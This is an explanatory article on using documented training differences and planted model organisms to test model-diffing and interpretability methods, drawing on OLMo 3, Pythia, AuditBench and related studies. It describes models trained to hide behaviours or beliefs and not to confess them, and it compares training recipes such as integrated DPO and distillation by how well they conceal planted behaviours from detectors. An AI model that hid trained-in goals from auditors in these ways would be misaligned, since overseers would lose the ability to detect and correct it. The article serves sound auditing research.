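# Documented training differences as ground truth for testing alignment and interpretability methods

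## What a recorded training history can and cannot tell a tester

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) until its predictions fit a large body of data. Developers choose the data and the procedure but do not write the behaviour by hand, so researchers have built methods for working out what training did. Model diffing compares two related models to find what training changed. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour. Other methods examine a model's activations, the internal vectors of numbers it computes while processing text, for properties that its answers do not show.

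Each of these methods produces a claim, for example that training made a model flatter its users. Checking that claim requires ground truth, a right answer known independently of the method. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that ground truth is rarely available. They ran two diffing methods on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both methods indicated that the newer version used more tables. A count confirmed that table use had risen, from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the change was undocumented, so an outsider could confirm it without knowing what in training had caused it, or whether the methods had missed something larger.

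Researchers get test models with known answers in two ways. They can train a model to have a chosen behaviour, which makes it a planted model, or model organism, and then test whether a method finds that behaviour. Or they can use a documented training difference, which is a recorded difference in how two models were trained that wasn't introduced to plant a test behaviour. How useful such a record is depends on what developers write down and publish, which depends on how they build a model.

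### From raw text to a chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages. The sizes given here are for OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of its training.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar text. Mid-training continues on a smaller, selected mix of 100 billion tokens, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. A short further stage trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

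Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training item is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and an automatic check scores them. For a math problem, the check compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. Training then reinforces the answers that scored above their group's average. OLMo 3 also uses a second language model as a judge for open-ended chat, so not all of its rewards are strictly verifiable.

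During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Two checkpoints and a record of what happened between them form the simplest documented training difference.

Before comparing two OLMo 3 checkpoints, though, a tester needs to check how each was trained. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the development team, describes several branches: Instruct models for short answers, Think models that reason at length first, and RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch's SFT stage starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so a comparison of base and Instruct includes the effects of a large amount of training on reasoning traces. The mid-training mix also contains instruction data and reasoning traces, which the developers included to prepare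 the model for post-training, so assistant-like behaviour found in the base model is not necessarily a false positive.

### Cause, effect and link

Ground truth can be split into three parts: the cause (what differed in training), the effect (what differs in the resulting model), and the link (which part of the cause produced which part of the effect). A method can be right about one part and wrong about another, and testers can know one part for certain in a test model without knowing the others.

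With a planted model, researchers narrowly fix the cause, the effect and the link between them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 planted models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For half of the models, the cause is 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 show the behaviour and 3,000 are ordinary chat. The rest learned from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. A second round of training then taught the models not to confess. The effect is the named behaviour, and the researchers confirmed that every model showed it more strongly than the untrained original. The link is known because the demonstrations were written to contain the behaviour.

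The answer key for a model with a planted behaviour can be very precise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes a marking scheme for models trained to love a particular animal. A finding gets five points for naming the animal, four for identifying a preference for similar animals (such as lions when the answer is cats), and two for only mentioning animals. The same paper is the main source of the worry that planted behaviours are too easy to find.

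Planting a behaviour in a model, however, has side effects that the training record does not list. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) call these side effects "collateral damage" in *How to train your model organism*. They re-examined 80 published planted models, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule, and scored them against the original model on a scale where 100% means no change. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7%. Naturalness of reasoning, measured by how hard it was for a judge to tell the planted model's reasoning from the original's, had fallen to 46.7%.

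Such damage can also distort test results. Kempf and colleagues tried two diffing methods on a model that others had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, but both reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional breakdowns, and one also reported invented facts. These were real effects of the fine-tuning, but a grader checking only for the documented assumption would have counted them all as errors.

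The record of a training difference can identify the cause exactly, down to the individual training example. Developers usually report the effect as a table of benchmark scores and a few remarks about what they were aiming for, and they mostly don't explain how the training difference produced it.

Knowing exactly what changed in training is not enough to predict how the model will change. Ettinger and colleagues found that adding more coding prompts to their preference data made the model worse at coding benchmarks. In another of their experiments, further SFT on the chosen responses from a preference dataset lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. A tester could not have predicted from the chosen responses alone whether training on them would improve the model, because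 that depended on the training method.

Developers sometimes record a specific change, its intended effect, and a comparison that connects the two. Preference data tend to favour long answers, because language-model judges and the usual ways of constructing pairs both do. To counter this, the OLMo 3 team filtered the chat portions of their preference data so that the chosen and rejected responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They report that the model's answers were substantially shorter with the filter than without it. For that comparison alone, the record is nearly as useful to a tester as a deliberately planted difference. Comparing the model before and after DPO instead measures the effect of the whole preference dataset, and a tester cannot infer from the developers' statement about the filter whether that effect should be longer or shorter answers.

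### Levels of openness

How much of this a tester can use depends on what the developer publishes. Releases fall roughly into five levels, each adding to the one above it.

| What the developer publishes | What a tester can newly check |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Whether a claimed difference shows in the model's outputs or activations |
| A described recipe | Whether the claim fits the training stages and data sources that the developer names |
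| The training data | Whether examples of the claimed kind exist, and how many |
| Intermediate checkpoints | At which point in training the difference appeared |
| Everything needed to rerun the training | Whether the difference disappears when the suspected data are left out |

Most models that people call open source reach only the top rows of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead uses the term "open-weight" for them, because their developers release neither training code nor datasets, and gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Weights alone are still useful because they give the tester a fixed object, whereas a commercial chat service can change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by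 as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. According to the paper, open weights are enough for measuring and comparing behaviour and for many questions about a model's internals. Questions about the role of training data often also require some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients (the adjustments to the weights computed from training examples).

A description of a training recipe is less useful to a tester than it seems if the data are undisclosed. *Instella* (2025), the report on another fully open model, notes that undisclosed data make it hard to check for contamination, meaning test questions that have slipped into the training set. This can seriously mislead researchers about what caused a result. Ettinger and colleagues describe the problem in RLVR research, where the leading open work used models with undisclosed mid-training data. Rewards unrelated to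 correct answers sometimes improved scores as much as proper rewards did, plausibly because mid-training had already included the test material. The RLVR stage was documented, but the gains may have come from the earlier stage, which outsiders could not inspect.

With the data released, a tester can search for such overlaps. Finding a matching example does not prove that it affected the model, because a large corpus contains examples of almost everything. Checkpoints help by showing when the behaviour changed. If a behaviour is absent after SFT and present after DPO, the preference stage brought it out, whatever the earlier data contained. Pythia, an older suite of open models, is useful for this because it comes with closely spaced checkpoints and its data in training order.

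OLMo 3 is the fullest current example of the last level. The release contains the intermediate checkpoints and final model of every stage. It also contains the exact data mixes used for pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage, and the larger pools the team drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone). Separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning datasets cover the Think and Instruct branches, and RL-Zero has its own. The code for training, data processing and evaluation is public, as are the training logs. The release also has sample mixes for researchers with small budgets, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

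A recorded training history makes counterfactual retraining possible, which means training again with altered data to see whether the behaviour changes. This is the most direct test of the link between training data and behaviour, but it is expensive. *Puro-2B* (2026) points out that a pipeline can be fully reproducible and still cost too much for a small group to rerun. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The late stages cost much less. A full sweep of learning rates for DPO, which trains on preference data, took about 18 hours with 64 processors per job, or no more than about $2,300 a job at the same price. Counterfactual retraining is therefore a realistic way to check claims about preference data, but most groups could not afford to use it to check claims about pretraining at this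 size.

Even a complete release does not let anyone reproduce the same weights. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and that different hardware adds long sums in different orders. Someone who follows an open recipe exactly therefore ends up with a slightly different model. If a tester changes the data and retrains, a difference from the original model may come from the changed data or from the rerun itself. Testers usually tell these apart by doing several runs with different random seeds.

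Donaghy and colleagues propose a stricter level of openness and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to meet it. They fixed the order of every operation so that an outsider can replay any single pretraining step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit. They did this because at every other level of openness, the tester has to take the developer's word that the released data are the data used, and a few undisclosed examples can be enough to insert a backdoor. Replay lets someone testing interpretability methods verify the cause, meaning what happened in training, but they still need experiments to establish the effect and its link to that cause.

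### Ten findings, two test models

An example with invented numbers shows how the missing parts affect a method's recall and precision. Recall is the fraction of known changes that the method found. Precision is the fraction of its findings that are correct.

Suppose a method returns ten findings about a planted model whose one known behaviour is flattery, and one of the ten is "the model flatters its users". Recall is 1 out of 1. Sheshadri and colleagues score their tests in much this way. An investigator agent, which is a language model with tools, questions the planted model and makes ten predictions, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best tool. These figures rank tools by how often they lead to the known answer, which is the benchmark's purpose. The other nine predictions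 don't affect the score. Precision is 1 out of 10 if all nine are wrong, but 3 out of 10 if two of them describe real side effects of the planting, and a tester can't tell from the answer key which is correct.

Now suppose the same method returns ten findings about a chat model, compared with its own checkpoint from before DPO. The developer has published all 260,000 preference pairs, about as many as OLMo 3 Instruct's preference dataset has prompts, and lists one intended change, shorter answers. One finding matches it. The developer mentions none of the other nine, such as "uses more headings" or "agrees more readily with the user's opinions", so the record doesn't show whether they are right or wrong. Precision is therefore undefined, since it could be anything from 1 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Recall against the published list is 1 out of 1, but this is little evidence that the method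 finds most changes, because training on 260,000 pairs surely changed more than one thing.

The tester can make some progress by measuring how often a claimed behaviour appears and in which model it is stronger. Kempf and colleagues collect both models' answers to 500 fresh prompts and have a judge decide for each prompt whether the behaviour is stronger in the model the finding names, stronger in the other model, or absent. The finding's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour is stronger in the named model. The two can differ widely. For example, a correct finding that one planted model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%.

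If six of the nine open findings pass such a check and three do no better than chance, the tester can count seven of the ten as real effects on these prompts. One checkpoint comes before DPO and the other after it, so the preference stage as a whole must have produced these effects, apart from whatever would change by chance in a rerun. Which of the 260,000 pairs were responsible remains open, and each answer would take a separate retraining run. Recall is even harder to measure because no list exists of the changes that all ten findings missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to differences a method has already found.

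## Why planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find

A planted model gives testers a definite answer to look for, but a good score means little if the planting itself reveals that answer. Most planted models come from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data about a single theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* presents a simple method that can often identify the theme from unrelated text.

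### The Activation Difference Lens

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, needs both the fine-tuned model and the original. Both models read the same 10,000 passages from a general text corpus. At each of the first five tokens, the researchers take the activations from the middle layer of each model and subtract the original's from the fine-tuned model's. They then average over the passages:

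$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{orig}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation vector at token position $j$ of passage $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular passage and leaves the shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

The next step turns this vector into words in one of two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and checks which tokens it would make likely. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, so that the model's next word tends to be one the vector represents. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning theme.

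Finally, the researchers add the vector back into the fine-tuned model while it answers unrelated questions. They multiply it by the largest factor that keeps the text coherent, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added. One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model included "a cozy cat coffee" in its answer. A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

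The full test covered 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent running on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers, then described what it thought the model had learned from fine-tuning. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant the agent had found the broad theme, and higher grades required specifics, such as the oven temperature in a false fact about cakes.

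| What the agent could use | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agents did well on the secret-word models, which openly talk about their game. Elsewhere the lens made most of the difference.

In another experiment on false-fact models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the pretrained base model instead of the chat model's. The difference then included the effects of all the ordinary post-training as well as the planting, yet the agent scored about as well as before. The planted theme was strong enough to detect among all the other changes from post-training.

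The researchers think this happens because of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by favouring cake in every context. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the constant bias towards the training topic was doing harm there. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that substituting the original's was disruptive in any direction.

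If overfitting to one theme causes the trace, adding other material should weaken it. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten planted ones weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2. But in Llama 3.2 1B, mixing the data also made the model learn the false facts less well. The trace may therefore have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker, which would make it harder to find by any method.

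### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models from two small chat models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They made each behaviour appear about equally often across training methods, to separate the effect of the method from the strength of the behaviour. The three behaviours are harmless: repeating false facts about baking cakes (such as that the oven should be at 450°F), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the topic is military.

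Six of the seven training methods start from a model already trained with DPO, then apply further DPO, SFT on example answers or SFT on invented documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour matched. On 435 test prompts, the OLMo cake models gave false facts in 23% to 31% of their answers, compared with 3% before planting. The Italian food models showed their preference in 9% to 15%. On unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average.

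The seventh method, integrated DPO, plants the behaviour during ordinary DPO training instead of in a separate step. OLMo 2's preference data are public, so the researchers could go back to the checkpoint before DPO and rerun that stage with the behaviour written into the data. Fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs carried the behaviour. For Italian food, the researchers rewrote the chosen answers in existing pairs about food. For submarines, they adapted pairs from another preference dataset. For cakes, they added new pairs whose two answers differed only in one false fact. The model learned the behaviour alongside everything else DPO taught it, much as it might pick up an accidental slant in real preference data. The Gemma versions are less realistic because the researchers ran OLMo's DPO stage on top of an already finished model.

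Another 96 models were distilled students. Each started as a clean model and was trained to imitate a planted model's answers to a set of prompts. The student and its teacher came from different families, one OLMo and the other Gemma, which was meant to rule out subliminal learning.

The broadest comparison used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles received activation differences from prompts unrelated to the behaviour. An investigator model, which was not told the behaviour, then guessed it from the oracles' descriptions. The table shows how often judges accepted the guess.

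| Models tested | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained by SFT on example answers | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained by SFT on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by separate DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Integrated DPO also gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores for steering with activation differences, for every behaviour and both model families. But the logit lens worked better on the integrated Italian food model than on several of the others.

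Distillation from a DPO-trained teacher hid the behaviour at least as well as integrated training and took much less compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four H100 processors, while separate fine-tuning took about half an hour on one A100. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted models are easy to read partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A student's training data contain the behaviour only among its teacher's ordinary answers, so the student would not pick up that style. They did not test this explanation. Distillation alone doesn't always help. The oracles read some students comparatively well when their teachers had only been prompted to show the behaviour. Some of these students also showed the behaviour more often where it didn't belong, which confounds the comparison.

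When behaviour strength was held fixed, mixing in unrelated data no longer gave a consistent benefit. In eight comparisons among the OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier result from the Activation Difference Lens. Matching behaviour strength may explain part of the conflict, but the two studies also used different detection methods and different unrelated data. About 36% of the main dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing turned out to be duplicates.

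Other choices had effects that would be hard to predict. When the researchers regenerated the submarine training data with a different procedure, the behaviour generally became harder to read, although the models mentioned submarines about as often. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method produced the most readable model. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the differences between training methods are not due only to chance. But the researchers checked this only on the cake models, which were already hard to read.

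When a benchmark plants behaviours in only one way, its results depend on how the behaviours were planted as well as on the method being tested. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models made in several ways, matching the strength of the behaviour across models and reporting it.

### Finding a diluted behaviour with Diff Mining

How well dilution hides a behaviour also depends on what the detection method looks at. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' predictions instead of their activations. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For each token $v$ and each stretch of text $x$, Diff Mining subtracts the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's:

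$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

With the recommended settings, it does this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary passages. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and it then returns the 100 tokens that appear most often across these lists.

This picks up changes that would never show in the model's writing. Fine-tuning on cake documents might raise "cake" from extremely unlikely to merely very unlikely in a passage about tax law. The model still wouldn't write the word, but if the same small rise occurs at thousands of positions, counting those rises reveals the change. The Activation Difference Lens depends on a stronger average signal.

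Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models with planted behaviours, whose training data ranged from undiluted to two parts ordinary text for each part planted. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent using its tokens scored higher. So a planted behaviour can seem realistically hard to find when the Activation Difference Lens fails, but still be easy to find with another method.

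They also tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining surfaced tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, matches the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate even where it doesn't belong. Some matches are much looser. "Math" counts towards the belief that reward models like answers reassuring the user that math can be difficult, but an auditor without the list would hardly guess that belief from the token. The tokens can point an auditor to the right area, but a fair test of discovery would ask the auditor to name the beliefs.

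A variant of the method groups tokens that rise together. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and about code comments, it separated a baking group from a programming group. A third group consisted almost entirely of words in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. Fine-tuning did produce this third group, but it reflects the format of the documents, not the false facts.

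### Scoring how natural a planted model is

If the planting method affects test results this much, testers need a way to judge a planted model before using it. Wang and colleagues propose checking the planted behaviour itself, general knowledge, chat quality, and the naturalness of the model's reasoning and activations. The activation check uses the Activation Difference Lens and measures what share of the resulting tokens relates to the planted behaviour, which would be zero for a fully natural model.

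They applied these checks to 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. Models trained on documents about cakes scored only 75% to 78% on activation naturalness, so the trace was still there. But the logit lens worked best on the models that had stayed closest to the original. Its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and naturalness of reasoning (0.58). When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 damaged models with DPO, the logit lens also tended to improve most where knowledge and chat quality recovered most.

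Crude planting may therefore make a test too hard as well as too easy. A constant lean towards one theme makes the behaviour easy to find, while general damage to the model may make its activations harder to read. The evidence is correlational, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage causes the poorer readings. The direction of the correlation also varies. In a new set of medical models with planted biases about patients' gender, age or race, higher chat quality went with fewer revealing tokens for the gender bias, but higher medical accuracy went with more of them for the race bias.

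Wang and colleagues also used the medical models to compare training recipes. Models trained with DPO kept more of the original model's abilities, especially its medical accuracy, than models trained with SFT. Mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of reasoning traces contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so, whereas *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the planted behaviour. Mixing could not have helped the medical models much, since their activations were at least 98.9% natural without it. Wang and colleagues' advice may not apply to models trained on tens of thousands of documents about one theme,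 because the medical models had instead learned to choose particular answers to exam questions.

Their preferred remedy is to average the planted model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{orig}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

This is the planted model at $q = 1$ and the original at $q = 0$. In the example traced in detail, a model with the age bias showed it about as often at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too rare to count as planted. As $q$ fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original's.

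### Planted models and ordinary training differences

All of these scores measure a planted model's closeness to the original model rather than to one that ordinary training has changed. A real post-training stage deliberately changes a model's knowledge, style and reasoning. A tester who wants a planted model to stand in for such a stage would need to know what traces the real stage leaves.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* comes closest to that comparison, because it also applies the lens to models with broader fine-tuning. Chat training left little or no detectable trace, and training vision-language models for a particular domain left a fainter one than narrow fine-tuning did. The researchers conclude that the strong traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning, which is a good reason to doubt that success on narrow planted models will carry over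 to chat training. The lens's results on chat training can't be scored, because there is no answer key. Other tools, such as crosscoders, have detected changes from chat training, so the lens finding no trace doesn't mean there was nothing to find.

The other three studies tested detection only on planted behaviours. Even the integrated DPO models, which have about a billion parameters, contain a single theme that the researchers chose and wrote into the data. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier training stages to be even harder to detect, but they altered only the DPO stage. None of this evidence shows whether detection methods do better or worse on documented training differences. Some natural changes, such as those in formatting or answer length, could even be easier to find than a planted fondness for submarines, because they can show up in almost every answer.

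Even with more realistic training, researchers still choose the planted behaviour, so they can make it harder to detect, match its strength across models and change one part of the training recipe at a time without changing the right answer. The integrated OLMo cake model gives false baking facts in about 31% of its answers to cake questions, so a method that finds nothing in that model has missed something.

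## Pretraining the same model on different data or with a different seed

Some documented training differences come from pretraining the same model twice, changing only the data or the random starting point. This is expensive, but several groups have done it and published the models.

### Pythia and its deduplicated copy

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a suite of language models that much of the later work builds on. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, all eight models trained on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps.

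Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at early steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The release includes a script that rebuilds every batch, so a tester can look up which data a model was trained on between two checkpoints. The early checkpoints are close enough together to show when induction heads, a well-studied mechanism for continuing repeated text, appear. Testers need to check which version they have, because a preliminary version is still online as "v0". The team replaced it in March 2023 after making small changes to batch sizes and learning rates.

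The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. The final models therefore saw fewer near-duplicates than those trained on the original Pile, but they also saw about half of their corpus twice. To separate these two differences, a tester can use the scores that Biderman and colleagues report at step 93,000, shortly before the second pass began.

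Deduplicating the training data had no clear benefit on the eight benchmarks tested. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% without deduplication and 76.3% with it. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the deduplicated models scored higher at all eight sizes, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. This suggests a small real effect, although the eight models in each set saw their training data in the same order, so the eight comparisons are not independent.

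A tester therefore has a precise record of how the training differed but knows almost nothing about how that difference affected the models. For example, if a diffing method reported that the deduplicated models were less repetitive, no published result would confirm or refute it.

### Changing the pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues came much closer to complete ground truth with a second experiment, in which they retrained models on counterfactual data. They took the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 7% of training, starting from the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end. Each model trained on the same text in the same order as before, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. They compared each retrained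 model with the original, which had the same training history up to the checkpoint where retraining began.

The first test was WinoBias, which checks whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical choices, so 0.5 means no bias. The pronoun change lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one.

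The second test, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Gender bias fell on this test too, most clearly in the larger models. But the scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers leave open whether the models or the benchmark caused this. LAMBADA scores barely moved, so the change had not simply damaged the models.

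The link between data and behaviour is unusually strong here because the text and its order stayed the same. The meaning of the WinoBias score is less certain. A model that answered "her" for everyone would choose the stereotypical pronoun for librarians but not for movers. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 0.5, the same as a model with no stereotypes. A diffing method that reported "uses feminine pronouns more often" would very probably be right about these pairs, but a report of "holds weaker stereotypes about occupations" would need a further test.

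The experiment also takes much less compute than full pretraining. The 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours to train, so repeating 7% of that training would take about 2,300. But Biderman and colleagues ran each retraining only once. They had decided against training several copies of every model because doing it rigorously would be "ruinously expensive", at about $10 million for 25 copies.

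### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Seed variation is the difference between models trained identically except for the seed.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured it for the smaller Pythia models. They added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size. All used the ordinary Pile and the original settings. Benchmark accuracy was much the same from seed to seed. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters, and in both the training loss had spiked.

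Individual answers were less stable. The researchers compared them using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement is 25% and two models agree on 62.5% of questions, kappa is 0.5. The Pythia seeds ended up with a kappa of roughly 0.5 on two sets of science questions. Two models with the same score can therefore get quite different questions right.

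Other measures hardly vary between seeds. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models, with six seeds for each of three architectures, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. Seed variation therefore depends on what is measured, and a tester has to check it separately for word probabilities, test answers and anything else of interest.

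*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) varied both the data and the seed. It used 25 data recipes, each with its own choice of sources, filters and proportions, and trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Some recipes differ by one source. For example, one version of Dolma 1.7, a 2.3-trillion-token corpus, omits Reddit posts and another omits code. Other recipes use different web collections, or apply a stricter quality filter to the same collection. Only the largest models, with 1 billion parameters, have three complete runs. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training. All the 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so those trained without Reddit posts saw more of everything else.

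Magnusson and colleagues originally built the suite to test whether developers can choose data for a large model by trying it on small ones. They measured decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs in which the recipe that does better on the small models also does better on the average of the three large runs. Decision accuracy was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters. The repeated large runs are more useful for testing interpretability methods. Their task accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds for some recipes on most tasks.

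Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured social bias in both suites. Their bias score is the share of test items on which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. Across the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia seeds, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, a similar test. The gap between the highest and lowest seeds was 3.94 points on CrowS-Pairs as a whole, but 19.44 points on its items about physical appearance. Van der Wal and colleagues had also found large variation in bias scores, which they suspect comes more from unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written items, than from real differences in bias.

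To compare data recipes, Yahia and colleagues tested one seed of each 1-billion-parameter model. The effects were mostly small and inconsistent. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. They also tested mixtures of Dolma 1.7 and another corpus, DCLM-Baseline. The StereoSet score did not rise steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, as it would be expected to if that corpus made models more biased. The score was 60.97% with no DCLM-Baseline, 61.82% with a quarter, 61.40% with half, 63.49% with three quarters and 61.92% with DCLM-Baseline alone.

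In every comparison Yahia and colleagues made, the model trained on Dolma 1.7 with a source removed had a higher, more biased physical-appearance score on CrowS-Pairs than the model trained on the full corpus. But these comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same full-corpus model. If that one run happened to score low, every other model would look more biased, whatever its training data. This is a serious possibility because scores on these items vary so widely between seeds. Repeating the comparisons with the two other full-corpus runs in DataDecide could settle the question.

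### Filtering out a topic or adding one

Removing a whole topic has clearer effects in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter architecture on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out biology text that could help someone make weapons. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weaker filter did the same during pretraining, but in the final 50-billion-token stage it kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

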